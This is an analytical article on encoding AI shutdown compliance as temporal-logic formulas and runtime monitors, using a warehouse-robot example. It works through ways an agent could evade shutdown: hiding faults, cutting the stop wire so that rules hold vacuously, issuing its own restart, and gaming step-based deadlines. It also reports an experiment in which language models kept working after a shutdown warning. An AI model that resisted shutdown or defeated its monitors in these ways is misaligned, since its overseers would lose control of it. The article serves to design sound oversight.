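# Encoding AI shutdown compliance in temporal logic and runtime monitors: what the translation keeps and what it loses

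## Shutdown requirements, and how behaviour is described as traces

Shutdown compliance means that an AI system stops operating when the people responsible for it tell it to. Before a machine can check this requirement, someone has to restate it in a language with exact rules, usually a temporal logic. Temporal logics are formal languages for stating what happens always, eventually, next, or until something else happens. Amir Pnueli proposed the best-known one, linear temporal logic (LTL), in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Once the requirement is written as a formula, a runtime monitor, a program that watches another system as it runs, can compare the system's behaviour with it.

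Researchers now apply this method to agents in which a large language model picks the next action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of such work and treats a safety requirement as a temporal-logic formula over the finite record of an agent's actions and states. It identifies translation from English into formal language as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. For shutdown, the difficulty starts before translation, because the English sentence covers several requirements at once.

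### What corrigibility asks for

The usual starting point is a workshop paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they list four things that this includes at the least:

- The agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
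- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when these break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
- It preserves their ability to correct or stop the system even while the system builds new subsystems or modifies itself, which means that it creates new agents only if those are corrigible too.

They then shrink the problem to a model with three steps. The agent acts; the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which; the agent acts once more. It picks whatever maximizes the expected value of a utility function U, a rule that gives a number to every way the three steps can go. The programmers also have a function U<sub>N</sub>, their first and possibly mistaken attempt at writing down their own goals. The task is to build U so that it meets five desiderata:

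1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause the press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only in so far as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent maximizes U<sub>N</sub>.

Soares and colleagues knew of no function that meets all five requirements, and philosophers still argue over the list. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) also discusses a shorter version by Elliott Thornley, in which the agent shuts down when the button is pressed, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad makes two changes to this version. He replaces the button press with a shutdown request, which need not come through a button, and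 he drops the ban on causing one, since an agent heading towards a catastrophe might do well to invite its own shutdown.

The desiderata speak almost entirely of incentives. An incentive is a fact about how an agent ranks its options, and a record of behaviour contains only the option that it took. Some invented numbers make the gap visible. Suppose an agent finds a fault in itself. If it reports the fault, its supervisor presses the button half the time, and an uninterrupted shift is worth 10 to the agent. If it hides the fault, the chance of a press falls to 10%, but hiding takes some effort, so the uninterrupted shift is worth only 9. Let c be the utility it gets from shutting down after a press. Then

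- reporting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c,
- hiding is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c,

and hiding wins whenever c is below 7.75. Soares and colleagues prove the general version: for any costly action that lowers the chance of a press there is some threshold, and an agent whose payoff for shutting down lies under it prefers that action. (Set the payoff too high and the agent gains an incentive to bring the press about.) Now take one agent with c = 7 and another with c = 8 and give both a shift in which no fault turns up. Their records can match line for line. The agent with c = 7 fails desideratum 2 all the same.

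Inferring motives from events can also suggest manipulation where there is none. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that spends extra effort on making a new subagent corrigible, which reassures the programmers and may make them less likely to press the button.

Tests on real models have the same ambiguity. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that their next request for a problem would run a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems, a criterion about recorded events. Three 2025 models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% or less for the two OpenAI models and to 72% for Grok 4. But when a team at DeepMind told three leading models that the way to shut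 themselves down was to keep requesting the next task, the resistance disappeared. The record therefore established that the models kept working after the warning, but not whether they preferred to stay on or had misread what the experimenters wanted.

Soares and colleagues expect a good design to leave the agent with no incentive to resist shutdown, and they think it unwise to build an agent that has the incentive and then block the ways of acting on it. Rules about events, and the programs that enforce them, block actions in this way, so nobody should expect them to solve the problem that Soares and colleagues posed in 2015. Their advantage is that people can apply them to a system that has no utility function, or has one that nobody can write down, which probably includes every agent that runs on a language model today.

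### A warehouse robot with a stop button

The example from here on is a robot that carries pallets around a warehouse at speed 0, 1, 2 or 3. Its brakes reduce its speed by one level per time step. A software agent drives the robot. The agent can start helper programs, such as one that plans routes or one that operates a loading door, and it can send messages to its human supervisor. A wire connects the supervisor's red button to a relay, an electrically operated switch that passes the stop signal to the agent.

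When the supervisor later remarks that she shut the robot down, the remark runs three events together:

- **press**: she pushes the button.
- **arrive**: the signal reaches the agent.
- **halted**: the agent has stopped acting. The wheels stand still and the agent gives no more commands, starts no programs and sends no messages. A robot that waits at speed 0 for a door to open has not halted.

In the 2015 model, the button press and the signal's arrival cannot occur separately, because the agent's observation tells it whether the programmers pressed the button. In a warehouse, a press may produce no arrival because the relay sticks or somebody, possibly the agent, cuts the wire. If the agent cuts it, the agent cannot disobey the signal, because the signal never arrives. A short circuit can also produce an arrival without a press. Once the signal arrives, halting still depends on the brakes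 and on what the agent decides to do with the signal.

People who build industrial machines already keep these stretches of time apart. The automation company Omron's glossary defines *overall stop time* as the longest time a control device needs to switch its output off after a detection device is activated, plus the response time of the machine itself. Schneider Electric's equipment manual *Calculating the Safety Response Time* also includes the delays of the hardware at both ends, such as a light curtain on the input side and a contactor (a heavy-duty relay) on the output side. The international standard on where to place safeguards, ISO 13855:2010, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS 16815 : 2019* (2019) reproduces, lists among the factors to consider the time a machine needs to reach a safe condition after the safeguard operates. These texts deal with ordinary machines rather than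 scheming agents, and they separate the stages because a person's hand can reach the blade during any of them.

Someone also has to decide what "halted" means. Soares and colleagues point out that shutting down is easy to define for a program on a single computer that has hardly affected the outside world, because it can save itself to disk and turn off the power. It is harder to define for an agent in the middle of constructing a building. If the agent drops control of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, but if it first has to take down what it has put up, parts of it must stay active for hours or days. The robot has a small version of this problem whenever the signal arrives while it is holding a pallet on raised forks. Whichever logic they use, the people who write the requirement have to decide whether the robot should lower the pallet first.

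The last basic fact, **intact**, means that the shutdown apparatus works: the button, the wire and relay, any monitor in between, and the stopping mechanism.

### Traces, and formulas about them

A trace is the step-by-step record of which basic facts hold during one run of a system. Here is one for the robot, with the speed added:

| Step | Speed | press | arrive | halted | intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
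| 0 | 2 | no | no | no | yes |
| 1 | 2 | no | no | no | yes |
| 2 | 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | 1 | no | no | no | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no | yes | yes |

Press and arrive hold only at the step where they happen, while halted holds for as long as the agent is stopped. The theory generally uses infinite traces, so Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, extend a finished run by repeating its final state forever. For the robot, this means repeating the last line of its trace.

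A trace property is the set of infinite traces that meet some requirement. Clarkson and Schneider model a system as the set T of all its possible traces. The system satisfies a property P if T ⊆ P, meaning that every run it can produce meets the requirement. A single run outside P therefore proves that the system fails, but even a million runs inside P don't prove that the next one will meet the requirement.

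LTL picks out trace properties with formulas. A formula is true or false at a given step of a trace, and a whole trace satisfies it if it is true at step 0. The usual connectives keep their meaning (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then"), and four temporal operators do most of the work:

- **G φ** ("always"): φ holds at this step and at every later one. *G intact*: the robot's shutdown apparatus never stops working.
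- **F φ** ("eventually"): φ holds at this step or at some later one. *F halted*: sooner or later the robot halts.
- **X φ** ("next"): φ holds at the following step. *X (speed = 1)*: one step from now the robot drives at speed 1, which is true at step 3 of the table.
- **φ W ψ** ("holds unless and until"): φ holds at every step before the first one where ψ holds, and if ψ never holds, φ holds forever. *¬halted W arrive*: the robot does not halt before a signal has arrived.

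None of the four specifies an amount of time. A bounded "eventually", **F<sub>≤k</sub> φ**, expresses deadlines. It is true if φ holds now or within the next k steps, so *F<sub>≤2</sub> halted* means that the robot halts within two steps. When time comes in discrete steps, this formula is shorthand for halted ∨ X halted ∨ X X halted, and the bounded operator adds no expressive power.

The table shows why it matters to treat the button press and the signal's arrival as separate events. F<sub>≤2</sub> halted is true at step 3, when the signal arrives, but false at step 2, when the supervisor presses the button, because the halt is then three steps away. The same run therefore meets a two-step deadline counted from the arrival but misses one counted from the press.

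### Safety and liveness

Some requirements forbid and others promise. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact.

A safety property rules out some "bad thing" that is detectable in a finite part of a trace and cannot be undone. P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can extend to a trace in P. In symbols, with σ<sub>i</sub> for the first i states of σ, for every σ ∉ P there is an i such that σ<sub>i</sub>β ∉ P for all infinite continuations β. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a rule that a program may not write to the network after it has read from a file. Anyone with the log can identify a forbidden write, and nothing the program does later undoes the violation.

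A liveness property requires a "good thing" that can still happen after any finite sequence of states. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some continuation β with αβ ∈ P. The standard example is guaranteed service, which requires that every request eventually gets a response. Even a year without a response doesn't prove a violation, because the response may still come.

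Many requirements are neither, but Alpern and Schneider show that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their example is the ordinary "until", which requires that an event of one kind eventually happens and that every event before it is of another kind. The first requirement is the liveness part and the second is the safety part. The operator W keeps only the safety part, so ¬halted W arrive does not require that a signal ever arrives.

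For the robot, F halted is a liveness property because the robot could still stop, however long it has been driving. F<sub>≤2</sub> halted is a safety property because if the robot has not halted at step 0, 1 or 2, no later halt can satisfy the formula. Similarly, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article, classifies the demand that a drone reach its target within 30 minutes as a safety property, even though it requires something to happen. Dantas and colleagues use "safety property" more loosely, for temporal-logic formulas in general, so F halted would qualify.

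Two kinds of software use such formulas: monitors and shields. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and gives a verdict on it. Some monitors also intervene. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that a shield blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a formula and a model of the environment.

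Leucker and Schallhart want a monitor for LTL to have three verdicts. It reports "true" if every continuation of the trace so far satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. With F<sub>≤2</sub> halted, a few lines of log are enough for the monitor to report "false" if the robot drives on past the deadline. With F halted, the monitor can never report "false", even after the robot has driven for ten years, because it could still halt later. For some requirements, even a complete, infinite trace would not be enough, because judging them requires analysing how several executions relate to one another (Finkbeiner, 2025, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*). The requirements to halt, keep the apparatus intact, pass shutdown on to helper programs and leave the supervisor's decision alone may differ in this respect, so we need to ask of each whether a single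 run can show that the system broke it.

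## Writing "halts when the signal arrives" as a formula

"The agent halts when the signal arrives" fits several formulas. "When" may mean at the same moment, directly afterwards or at some later time, and the sentence doesn't specify how long the halt lasts. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) lists 22 templates, called patterns, derived from 245 requirements in robotics papers. Six of the patterns concern triggers. One of these, "instantaneous reaction", doesn't suit the warehouse robot, because only a robot that is already standing still when the signal arrives can satisfy its formula, G(arrive → halted).

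### From "eventually" to a deadline

The catalogue's "delayed reaction" gives

**G(arrive → F halted)**

This formula requires the robot to halt at some point after every arrival of the signal. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) still offers this template for robots in its pattern library. It is nearly useless for shutdown because the robot can keep working for the rest of the shift, or the year, and still comply. Like F halted, the formula is a liveness property, since any finite trace can be extended to satisfy it by adding "halted" forever.

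"Prompt reaction" removes the delay:

**G(arrive → X halted)**

This is a safety property because if the signal arrives and the robot does not halt at the next step, nothing later can undo the violation. But if the robot is moving at speed 2 when the signal arrives, the brakes need two steps, and the robot violates the formula even though the agent braked as hard as it could. The robot can comply only by staying at or below speed 1 whenever a signal might arrive. Factory robots also cannot stop instantly. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, from the US workplace-safety agency OSHA, draws the boundary of a robot's restricted space from the maximum distance the robot can travel after the limiting device has acted.

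The formula's meaning also depends on how finely the record is divided into steps. *Events in Property Patterns* illustrates this with a trace in which a fact *a* is true at the first step and false at the second. X a is false at the first step, but becomes true if the record repeats that step. Repeating a step never changes the value of G a. So if the warehouse upgrades its logger from one line per second to ten, a formula that uses X to set the deadline gives the robot a tenth of the time to stop.

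What the supervisor probably wants is a deadline:

**G(arrive → F<sub>≤k</sub> halted)**

None of the six trigger patterns in the robot catalogue includes a time bound. *Bounded Response*, a pattern from another collection, does. Its example is a machine that must inform its user within 11 time units of assuming a malfunction. For the warehouse robot, k = 3 is the smallest bound it can meet when moving at top speed. If the robot has to lower a pallet first, k must include the steps for that.

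As with F halted, the deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. Henzinger (1992) observes in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that, in real-time systems generally, response is a classical liveness property, but bounded response "has many characteristics of safety". He attributes this to the implicit "liveliness" of time. The robot can delay halting, but the deadline still arrives because time passes whatever the robot does.

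This argument holds only if steps follow a clock. Many software agents produce a log with one line per command, so "within three steps" means "within three more commands", and a command that runs all night counts as one step. In such a log the agent controls how fast the deadline approaches, and Henzinger's reason for calling the property a safety property no longer applies. Choosing k sets a time limit only if the length of a step is also fixed.

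A deadline alone still lets the robot stand still at step 5 and drive off at step 6. To rule this out, we need one more basic fact, **restart**: an authorised person releases the robot. The formula becomes

**G(arrive → F<sub>≤k</sub> (halted W restart))**

Within k steps of every arrival, the robot must begin a halt that lasts until someone releases it, or forever if nobody does. This is again a safety property. After an arrival at step i, the lasting halt can begin at any of the k + 1 steps from i to i + k. The formula fails only if, for each of these steps, the robot is active at that step or a later one, with no release in between. A finite record can show this because there are finitely many steps to rule out, and each is ruled out at a finite step. Without the deadline, the lasting halt could always begin later, so no finite record could rule it out, and the property would again be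 liveness.

If restart holds at step 4, then "halted W restart" is true at step 4 whatever the robot is doing, because the operator W requires halted only *before* the restart. A release sent before the press but received one step after the stop signal would therefore cancel the stop, and the robot would never need to slow down. The simplest repair is to define restart so that it holds only at steps where the robot is halted.

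Even with this repair, the formula lets the agent keep acting for up to k steps after the signal, so the agent can still start a helper program or send its supervisor a message.

### When the halt ends the record

If the signal makes the operating system kill the agent's process, and that process was also writing the log, the log ends with the line "arrive, speed 2, not halted". Records in research on language-model agents are normally finite, and Dantas and colleagues evaluate them with LTL<sub>f</sub>, a version of LTL for finite traces.

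*Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) defines X φ in LTL<sub>f</sub> as true at a step only if a following step exists and φ holds there. At the last step, X φ is therefore false for every φ, so the agent that shut down at once violates G(arrive → X halted). It also violates the versions with F, because F halted requires halted to be true at some remaining step, and F<sub>≤k</sub> is shorthand for nested X's.

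The usual repair is a second operator, *weak next*, written X<sub>w</sub>, which is true at the end of the trace. *LeanLTL* (2025) gives the equivalence

X<sub>w</sub> φ ≡ X φ ∨ ¬X ⊤

where ⊤ is the formula that is always true: either φ holds at the next step or there is no next step. The operator W needs no repair. *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) lets φ W ψ hold if φ lasts until the end of time, so "halted W restart" survives the end of the log.

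Because there are two kinds of "next", the position of a negation can change what a formula means. Let *driving* mean ¬halted. "After a signal, the robot is not driving at the next step" can be written as G(arrive → ¬X driving) or G(arrive → X ¬driving). These formulas are equivalent on infinite traces, but *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) points out that ¬X φ and X ¬φ are not equivalent on finite ones. Suppose the agent is killed when the signal arrives, so the trace ends there. At that last line, X driving is false, so ¬X driving is true and the agent passes the first formula. X ¬driving is also false, so the agent fails the second.

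Weak next accepts every record that breaks off, including one that ends because the disk was full or because the agent stopped logging and drove on. *Asynchronous Composition of LTL Properties over Infinite and Finite Traces* (2023) uses an even more permissive semantics, in which whenever an infinite trace satisfies a property, all its finite beginnings satisfy it too. Under this semantics, the record of a robot that has ignored the signal for a year still satisfies G(arrive → F halted), because that record is the beginning of some infinite trace in which the robot halts the next morning.

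Clarkson and Schneider's convention of repeating the final state forever avoids the second "next". But it gives the wrong result on the killed agent's log, where the final state is "speed 2, not halted", because repeating that state produces a robot that drives forever. The convention works only if the last line records the halt, and a killed process cannot write that line. A recorder outside the agent can, for instance by reading the wheel sensors and checking whether the process still exists. This looks like the better repair, because the log then contains evidence of a halt, whereas weak next treats the absence of a next entry as a halt.

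### What counts as halted

The recorder needs a definition of "halted". In their 2015 model, Soares and colleagues assume a predicate that picks out which final actions constitute a shutdown. For their agent in the middle of constructing a building, the definition determines what the deadline guarantees. If "halted" means that the agent gives no more commands, it can meet k = 1 by abandoning a crane with a steel beam in the air. If "halted" means that the site is safe and the agent has stopped, k has to cover hours or days, during which the agent still commands the crane. A compromise might count the agent as halted while it does nothing except make the site safe. The agent could then meet any deadline at once and carry on indefinitely, as long as its work fits that description. Soares and colleagues see a related danger in any policy that requires the agent to dispose of dangerous materials,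 because the agent may comply in a way nobody intended.

Machine builders have had to settle a smaller version of this question. The European standard EN 60204-1 distinguishes three ways to stop, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises as follows:

- **Category 0**: cut the power to the actuators (the motors and other parts that produce movement) immediately. The stop is uncontrolled.
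- **Category 1**: bring the machine to a controlled stop with the power on, then cut the power.
- **Category 2**: bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on.

*Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, says that categories 0 and 1 are suitable for shutdown in the event of danger, while category 2 is only for changing the operating mode. Control Design's trade-press article *how machines stop in emergency situations* lists the same three categories in the American standard NFPA 79 and assigns emergency stops to category 1. The *Safety Manual* from the robot manufacturer Techman Robot also assigns its emergency-stop button to category 1, with category 0 as the fallback for some faults.

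Each category gives "halted" a different meaning for the warehouse robot. A category 0 stop is the fastest to trigger, but it may be the most dangerous when the robot is holding a pallet on raised forks. OSHA warns that a loss of hydraulic pressure can drop a robot's arm on a worker, and forks held up by pressure or power could fall in the same way. A category 1 stop gives the robot time to lower the pallet. After a category 2 stop, the robot stands still only because its software sends no command to move, so "halted W restart" depends at every step on the agent's continued cooperation. After a category 0 or 1 stop, the wheels have no power, so the robot cannot drive even if the agent commands it to. For an agent whose compliance is in doubt, I expect that difference to matter more than the smoothness of the stop.

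The categories describe only what happens to the actuators. After any of these stops, the agent may keep running on its computer, where it can start programs and send messages. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* applies more broadly, requiring a stop to end all robot motion and the other hazardous functions in the cell, the robot's work area. The three categories have close counterparts in software: killing the process immediately, letting it save its work before killing it, and pausing it while keeping it in memory. Since "halted" for the warehouse robot also covers commands, programs and messages, a category 1 stop for both the motors and the software fits best. The agent gets k steps to brake, lower the pallet and save its work, and then a device outside the agent cuts the motor power and ends the process.

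### Who may issue "restart"

In the formula, restart is a basic fact like any other, and the logic doesn't restrict who can make it true. If the agent can, "halted W restart" adds nothing to the plain deadline, because the agent can halt for one step, make restart true itself and drive on.

Machine makers treat release as a separate act with its own conditions. The Techman manual requires the user to confirm, once the robot has stopped, that there are no hazardous conditions before releasing the emergency-stop button by hand. When an external safeguard triggers the stop, Techman Robot lets the customer choose between manual and automatic resumption. Automatic resumption makes sense if the robot stopped only because a person was in its path, but not if the supervisor stopped it because she distrusts the agent, since no sensor can detect that this reason has gone away. OSHA's manual defines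 "single point of control" to mean that when one source controls the start of the robot's motion, no other source can override it. In the warehouse, this would prevent the route-planning helper, or a scheduling system in another building, from restarting the robot.

In a single-author preprint, *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) proposes a cryptographic version for language-model agents. When a halt persists, the system assembles evidence that includes the cause of the halt and a fingerprint of the trace so far. A registered human adds a decision to resume, deny or recalibrate, then signs the evidence and the decision with a private key that the system does not have. The verifier rejects a decision that is too old or whose event number it has already accepted, so an agent cannot reuse a past release. A denial fits the formula unchanged, because W does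 not require a restart to ever happen.

In Fernandez's tests, the verifier caught all nine kinds of attack on 200 freshly signed records. When two people had to sign, it rejected all 2,000 attempts that used one captured key. These tests cover forgery, which standard signatures were likely to prevent. Fernandez states that the scheme does not stop a key holder from signing a malicious decision. The scheme also leaves the human dependent on evidence the system has assembled, and an agent that can write to its supervisor may be able to persuade her to sign without forging anything.

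### Cutting the wire

All the versions so far have the form G(arrive → χ), where χ describes some kind of halt. An implication with a false first half is true, so if arrive is false at every step of a trace, arrive → χ is true at every step and G(arrive → χ) is true of the whole trace. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. It holds for any χ, however strictly χ defines "halted", so an agent that disconnects the relay before the first signal satisfies every version, including the one with the deadline and the signed restart.

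The formula can make disconnection advantageous. Suppose the deadline is k = 2. While a signal might arrive, the robot has to stay at speed 2 or below, because it needs three steps to stop from speed 3. With the wire cut, no signal can arrive, so the robot may drive at speed 3. A planning program that maximizes the number of pallets moved, subject to the formula, would therefore open the relay if it could operate it, even if the program had no goal of staying on.

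The obvious remedy is to start the clock at the button:

**G(press → F<sub>≤m</sub> (halted W restart))**

The bound m has to include the time that the signal spends in the wire. In the warehouse the signal takes one step and the brakes up to three, so m = 4. The formula remains a safety property by the same argument as before. It now covers the button, wire and relay along with the agent, as a comparison of four runs shows:

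| Run | Rule with arrive | Rule with press |
|---|---|---|
| The relay sticks, the supervisor presses, the robot drives on | satisfied | violated |
| The agent cuts the wire, the supervisor presses, the robot drives on | satisfied | violated |
| A short circuit sends a signal, nobody presses, the robot drives on | violated | satisfied |
| The agent cuts the wire, nobody ever presses | satisfied | satisfied |

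A press that fails to stop the robot now counts as a violation, whoever caused the failure. This is better for the supervisor, who needs the robot to stop and can assign blame later. But the agent cannot guarantee the property alone, since a stuck relay can keep the signal from reaching even an obedient agent. The short circuit is a reason to keep the rule with arrive as well, because an agent allowed to ignore signals whenever it judges that nobody pressed the button could use that as an excuse to ignore real ones. The recorder also needs its own sensor at the button. If it detects presses only through the wire to the relay, cutting that wire makes both press and arrive false in the record, and the new rule is satisfied trivially, just as the old one was.

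Even with a good sensor, the violation appears late. If the robot cuts the wire at step 10 and the supervisor first presses the button at step 50,000, the trace satisfies the rule until step 50,004. By then, the robot has already failed to stop for whatever made her press. If she never presses, the violation never appears, because the rule with press is vacuously true of any trace without one. A robot that cuts its own wire and is never told to stop therefore satisfies both rules. Counting the cut itself as a violation requires a separate rule about the fact "intact", because no requirement about halting covers it.

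## A monitor that stops the agent itself

Suppose the wire is intact and the stop signal arrives. The supervisor wants a program that reads the robot's log as it grows, detects when the robot breaks the rule and, if possible, stops the robot. Because the log covers only the run so far, the program is limited in what it can determine and enforce.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) classifies unfinished traces by the three verdicts of an LTL monitor. A trace is *good* if the verdict is "true" and *bad* if it is "false". It is *ugly* if the verdict is "inconclusive" and no further observation can change it, so the supervisor loses nothing by switching the monitor off. A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly traces. All safety properties are monitorable, and so are some other formulas.

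For the rule without a deadline, G(arrive → F halted), every trace is ugly. Whatever the log contains so far, the run satisfies the formula if the robot stands still at every later step, because every arrival then has a halt after it. The run violates the formula if the signal arrives at every later step and the robot never halts again. Both continuations are always possible, so the monitor reports "inconclusive" forever. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) give this proof in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* for "every request is eventually acknowledged", which has the same form, and conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for it. Of the definitions of monitorability they compare, the weakest requires only that at least one finite trace gets a definite verdict, and the halting rule fails even that.

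Formulas of this kind are common. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 formulas from a survey of specifications, and 43 of the monitors (44 by a later count in the same paper) had a single state, whose output is "inconclusive" whatever happens. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) discusses a rule of the same form for language-model agents, that a valid invoice must eventually be paid.

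To get some use from such formulas, Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, replace a property with its best safety approximation, the strongest safety property that follows from it. They prove that a monitor for the approximation reports "false" on exactly the same traces as a monitor for the original. For the mixed rule "after the signal, halt eventually and start no more helper programs", the approximation drops the first half and keeps the second, so the monitor still catches an agent that starts a helper after the signal. But if the rule is only "halt eventually", no finite trace violates it, so the approximation allows everything.

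Another option is to add verdicts. Winkler and colleagues use four for finite traces: permanently satisfied, currently satisfied, currently violated and permanently violated. G(arrive → F halted) is "currently violated" from the signal's arrival until the robot halts, and "currently satisfied" after that. The supervisor therefore sees a warning for as long as the signal is unanswered. The warning is the same whether the robot is braking or has ignored her for an hour, because the formula sets no deadline.

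### A monitor with four states

The version with a deadline, G(arrive → F<sub>≤2</sub> halted), does get verdicts. Bauer and colleagues give a general construction for the monitor. It translates the formula and its negation into two automata over infinite traces, marks the states from which an acceptable continuation still exists, and merges the results into one deterministic machine. In the worst case the machine's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but for the 54 monitorable formulas in their collection the number of states was in the same range as the formula's length. For a limit of two steps, we can build the machine by hand. At each step it reads whether arrive and halted hold, and moves between four states:

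- **Idle**: no signal is waiting for an answer. If a signal arrives and the robot is not halted, the monitor moves to *two left*. Otherwise it stays idle.
- **Two left**: the robot has two more steps. If it is halted at the next step, the monitor returns to idle, and if not, it moves to *one left*.
- **One left**: if the robot is halted at the next step, the monitor returns to idle, and if not, it moves to *violated*.
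- **Violated**: the monitor stays here whatever follows.

The verdict is "false" in the last state and "inconclusive" in the other three. A second signal during the countdown changes nothing, because its deadline is later and a single halt satisfies both.

The table compares the compliant run from the earlier example with one in which the agent starts braking one step late. The signal arrives at step 3 in both runs.

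| Step | Speed, prompt braking | Monitor | Speed, late braking | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | idle | 2 | idle |
| 3 | 2 | two left | 2 | two left |
| 4 | 1 | one left | 2 | one left |
| 5 | 0 (halted) | idle | 1 | violated |
| 6 | 0 (halted) | idle | 0 (halted) | violated |

In the second run the monitor reports the violation at step 5, the first moment at which no continuation can satisfy the formula, and the halt at step 6 comes too late to change the verdict. The monitor never reports "true" for the halting rule, even in the first run, because another signal may arrive later and the robot may ignore it. The best result the supervisor can get is therefore no report at all. Other rules can receive a "true" verdict. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a program that must not start a thread before it has finished initialising, where the monitor can report "true" once initialisation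 finishes with no thread started.

The version with a release, G(arrive → F<sub>≤2</sub> (halted W restart)), needs only one more state. A halt doesn't end the countdown, since the robot could drive off again. If the robot is halted when the two steps are up, the monitor enters the new state, *held*. It stays there until someone releases the robot, but goes to *violated* if the robot moves first. A release during the countdown returns the monitor to idle.

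Neither machine contains anything about the agent. Bauer and colleagues point out that runtime verification works on black-box systems for which nobody has a model. If the log is accurate, a language model with billions of parameters is as easy to monitor this way as a ten-line script.

### From reporting to stopping

So far the monitor only reports. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007) state in the technical-report version of their paper that runtime verification detects violations and does not influence the program's behavior. To enforce a rule, the monitor has to sit between the agent and the machine and let through only the commands that the rule allows.

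*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) characterises the policies that a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program's execution when its only power is to end the program. Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result as showing that execution monitoring can enforce only safety properties on traces. The monitor has to decide from the record so far. If every violation of a policy shows at some finite step, the monitor can end the program just before the action that would cause it, but if a violation never shows, there is no particular step at which the monitor should act.

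The halting rule with a deadline is a safety property. Schneider showed that a monitor that stops the agent can enforce only safety properties, but it cannot enforce all of them. For example, it cannot enforce the rule that the loading door must open within two steps of a fire alarm, G(alarm → F<sub>≤2</sub> open). The same four-state machine checks this rule, with alarm and open in place of arrive and halted, but an agent can break the rule by doing nothing. When the monitor is in the state *one left*, the next clock tick completes the violation. No monitor can prevent that tick, and ending the agent's program leaves the door shut. Basin et al. refine Schneider's setting by separating the events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick. To enforce a deadline, a monitor has to act before the last tick.

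A press of the stop button and the arrival of the signal are also events that the monitor can observe but not prevent. For the halting rule, however, the monitor doesn't need to prevent any of these events. It can end the agent's program while there is still time, which is what the rule demands. Termination is the only remedy that Schneider's monitors have. With most rules, it limits the damage by leaving a file unread or a payment unsent, but it also stops the program from doing its job.

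Killing the agent's process stops its software directly, since a process that no longer exists can't give commands, start programs or send messages. It stops the wheels only if the robot halts when commands stop arriving. If the motor controller follows its last instruction until it gets a new one, and that instruction was "speed 2", the robot will keep driving through the warehouse with nobody in control. In that case, the monitor also needs to be able to apply the brakes.

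### Monitors that insert and suppress actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) describe monitors with wider powers in *Edit Automata*. An edit automaton can end the program, suppress an action while the program carries on, or insert an action of its own. With the robot, it can discard a command to accelerate and send one to brake. *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* applies a variant of this idea to networks of industrial controllers that an attacker may have corrupted. The monitors suppress a controller's incorrect actions and issue correct ones when the controller fails to. The properties they enforce concern timing, as a stopping deadline does.

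Braking reduces the robot's speed by one level per step, so the monitor must take over no later than when the number of steps left equals the speed. Suppose the limit is three steps and the signal arrives at step 10, with the robot at speed 1. The robot must be halted by step 13. If the agent accelerates to speed 2 at step 11, the robot needs both remaining steps to stop, so from then on the monitor must replace every command other than "brake". A monitor that only reported violations would report nothing before step 13. The monitor checks each command before it reaches the motors, so it changes nothing for an agent that was going to brake anyway.

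If the robot is moving too fast to stop within the limit when the signal arrives, even an immediate reaction is too late. Preventing this requires a component that restricts the robot's speed before any signal arrives. Machines that are unsafe to stop abruptly need even more planning.

In later work, the three researchers showed that edit automata can also enforce *infinite renewal properties*, some of which are not safety properties. A property belongs to this class if an infinite run satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of the run's finite beginnings do. To test G(arrive → F halted), we count a finite log as compliant if every arrival in it has a halt at the same step or later.

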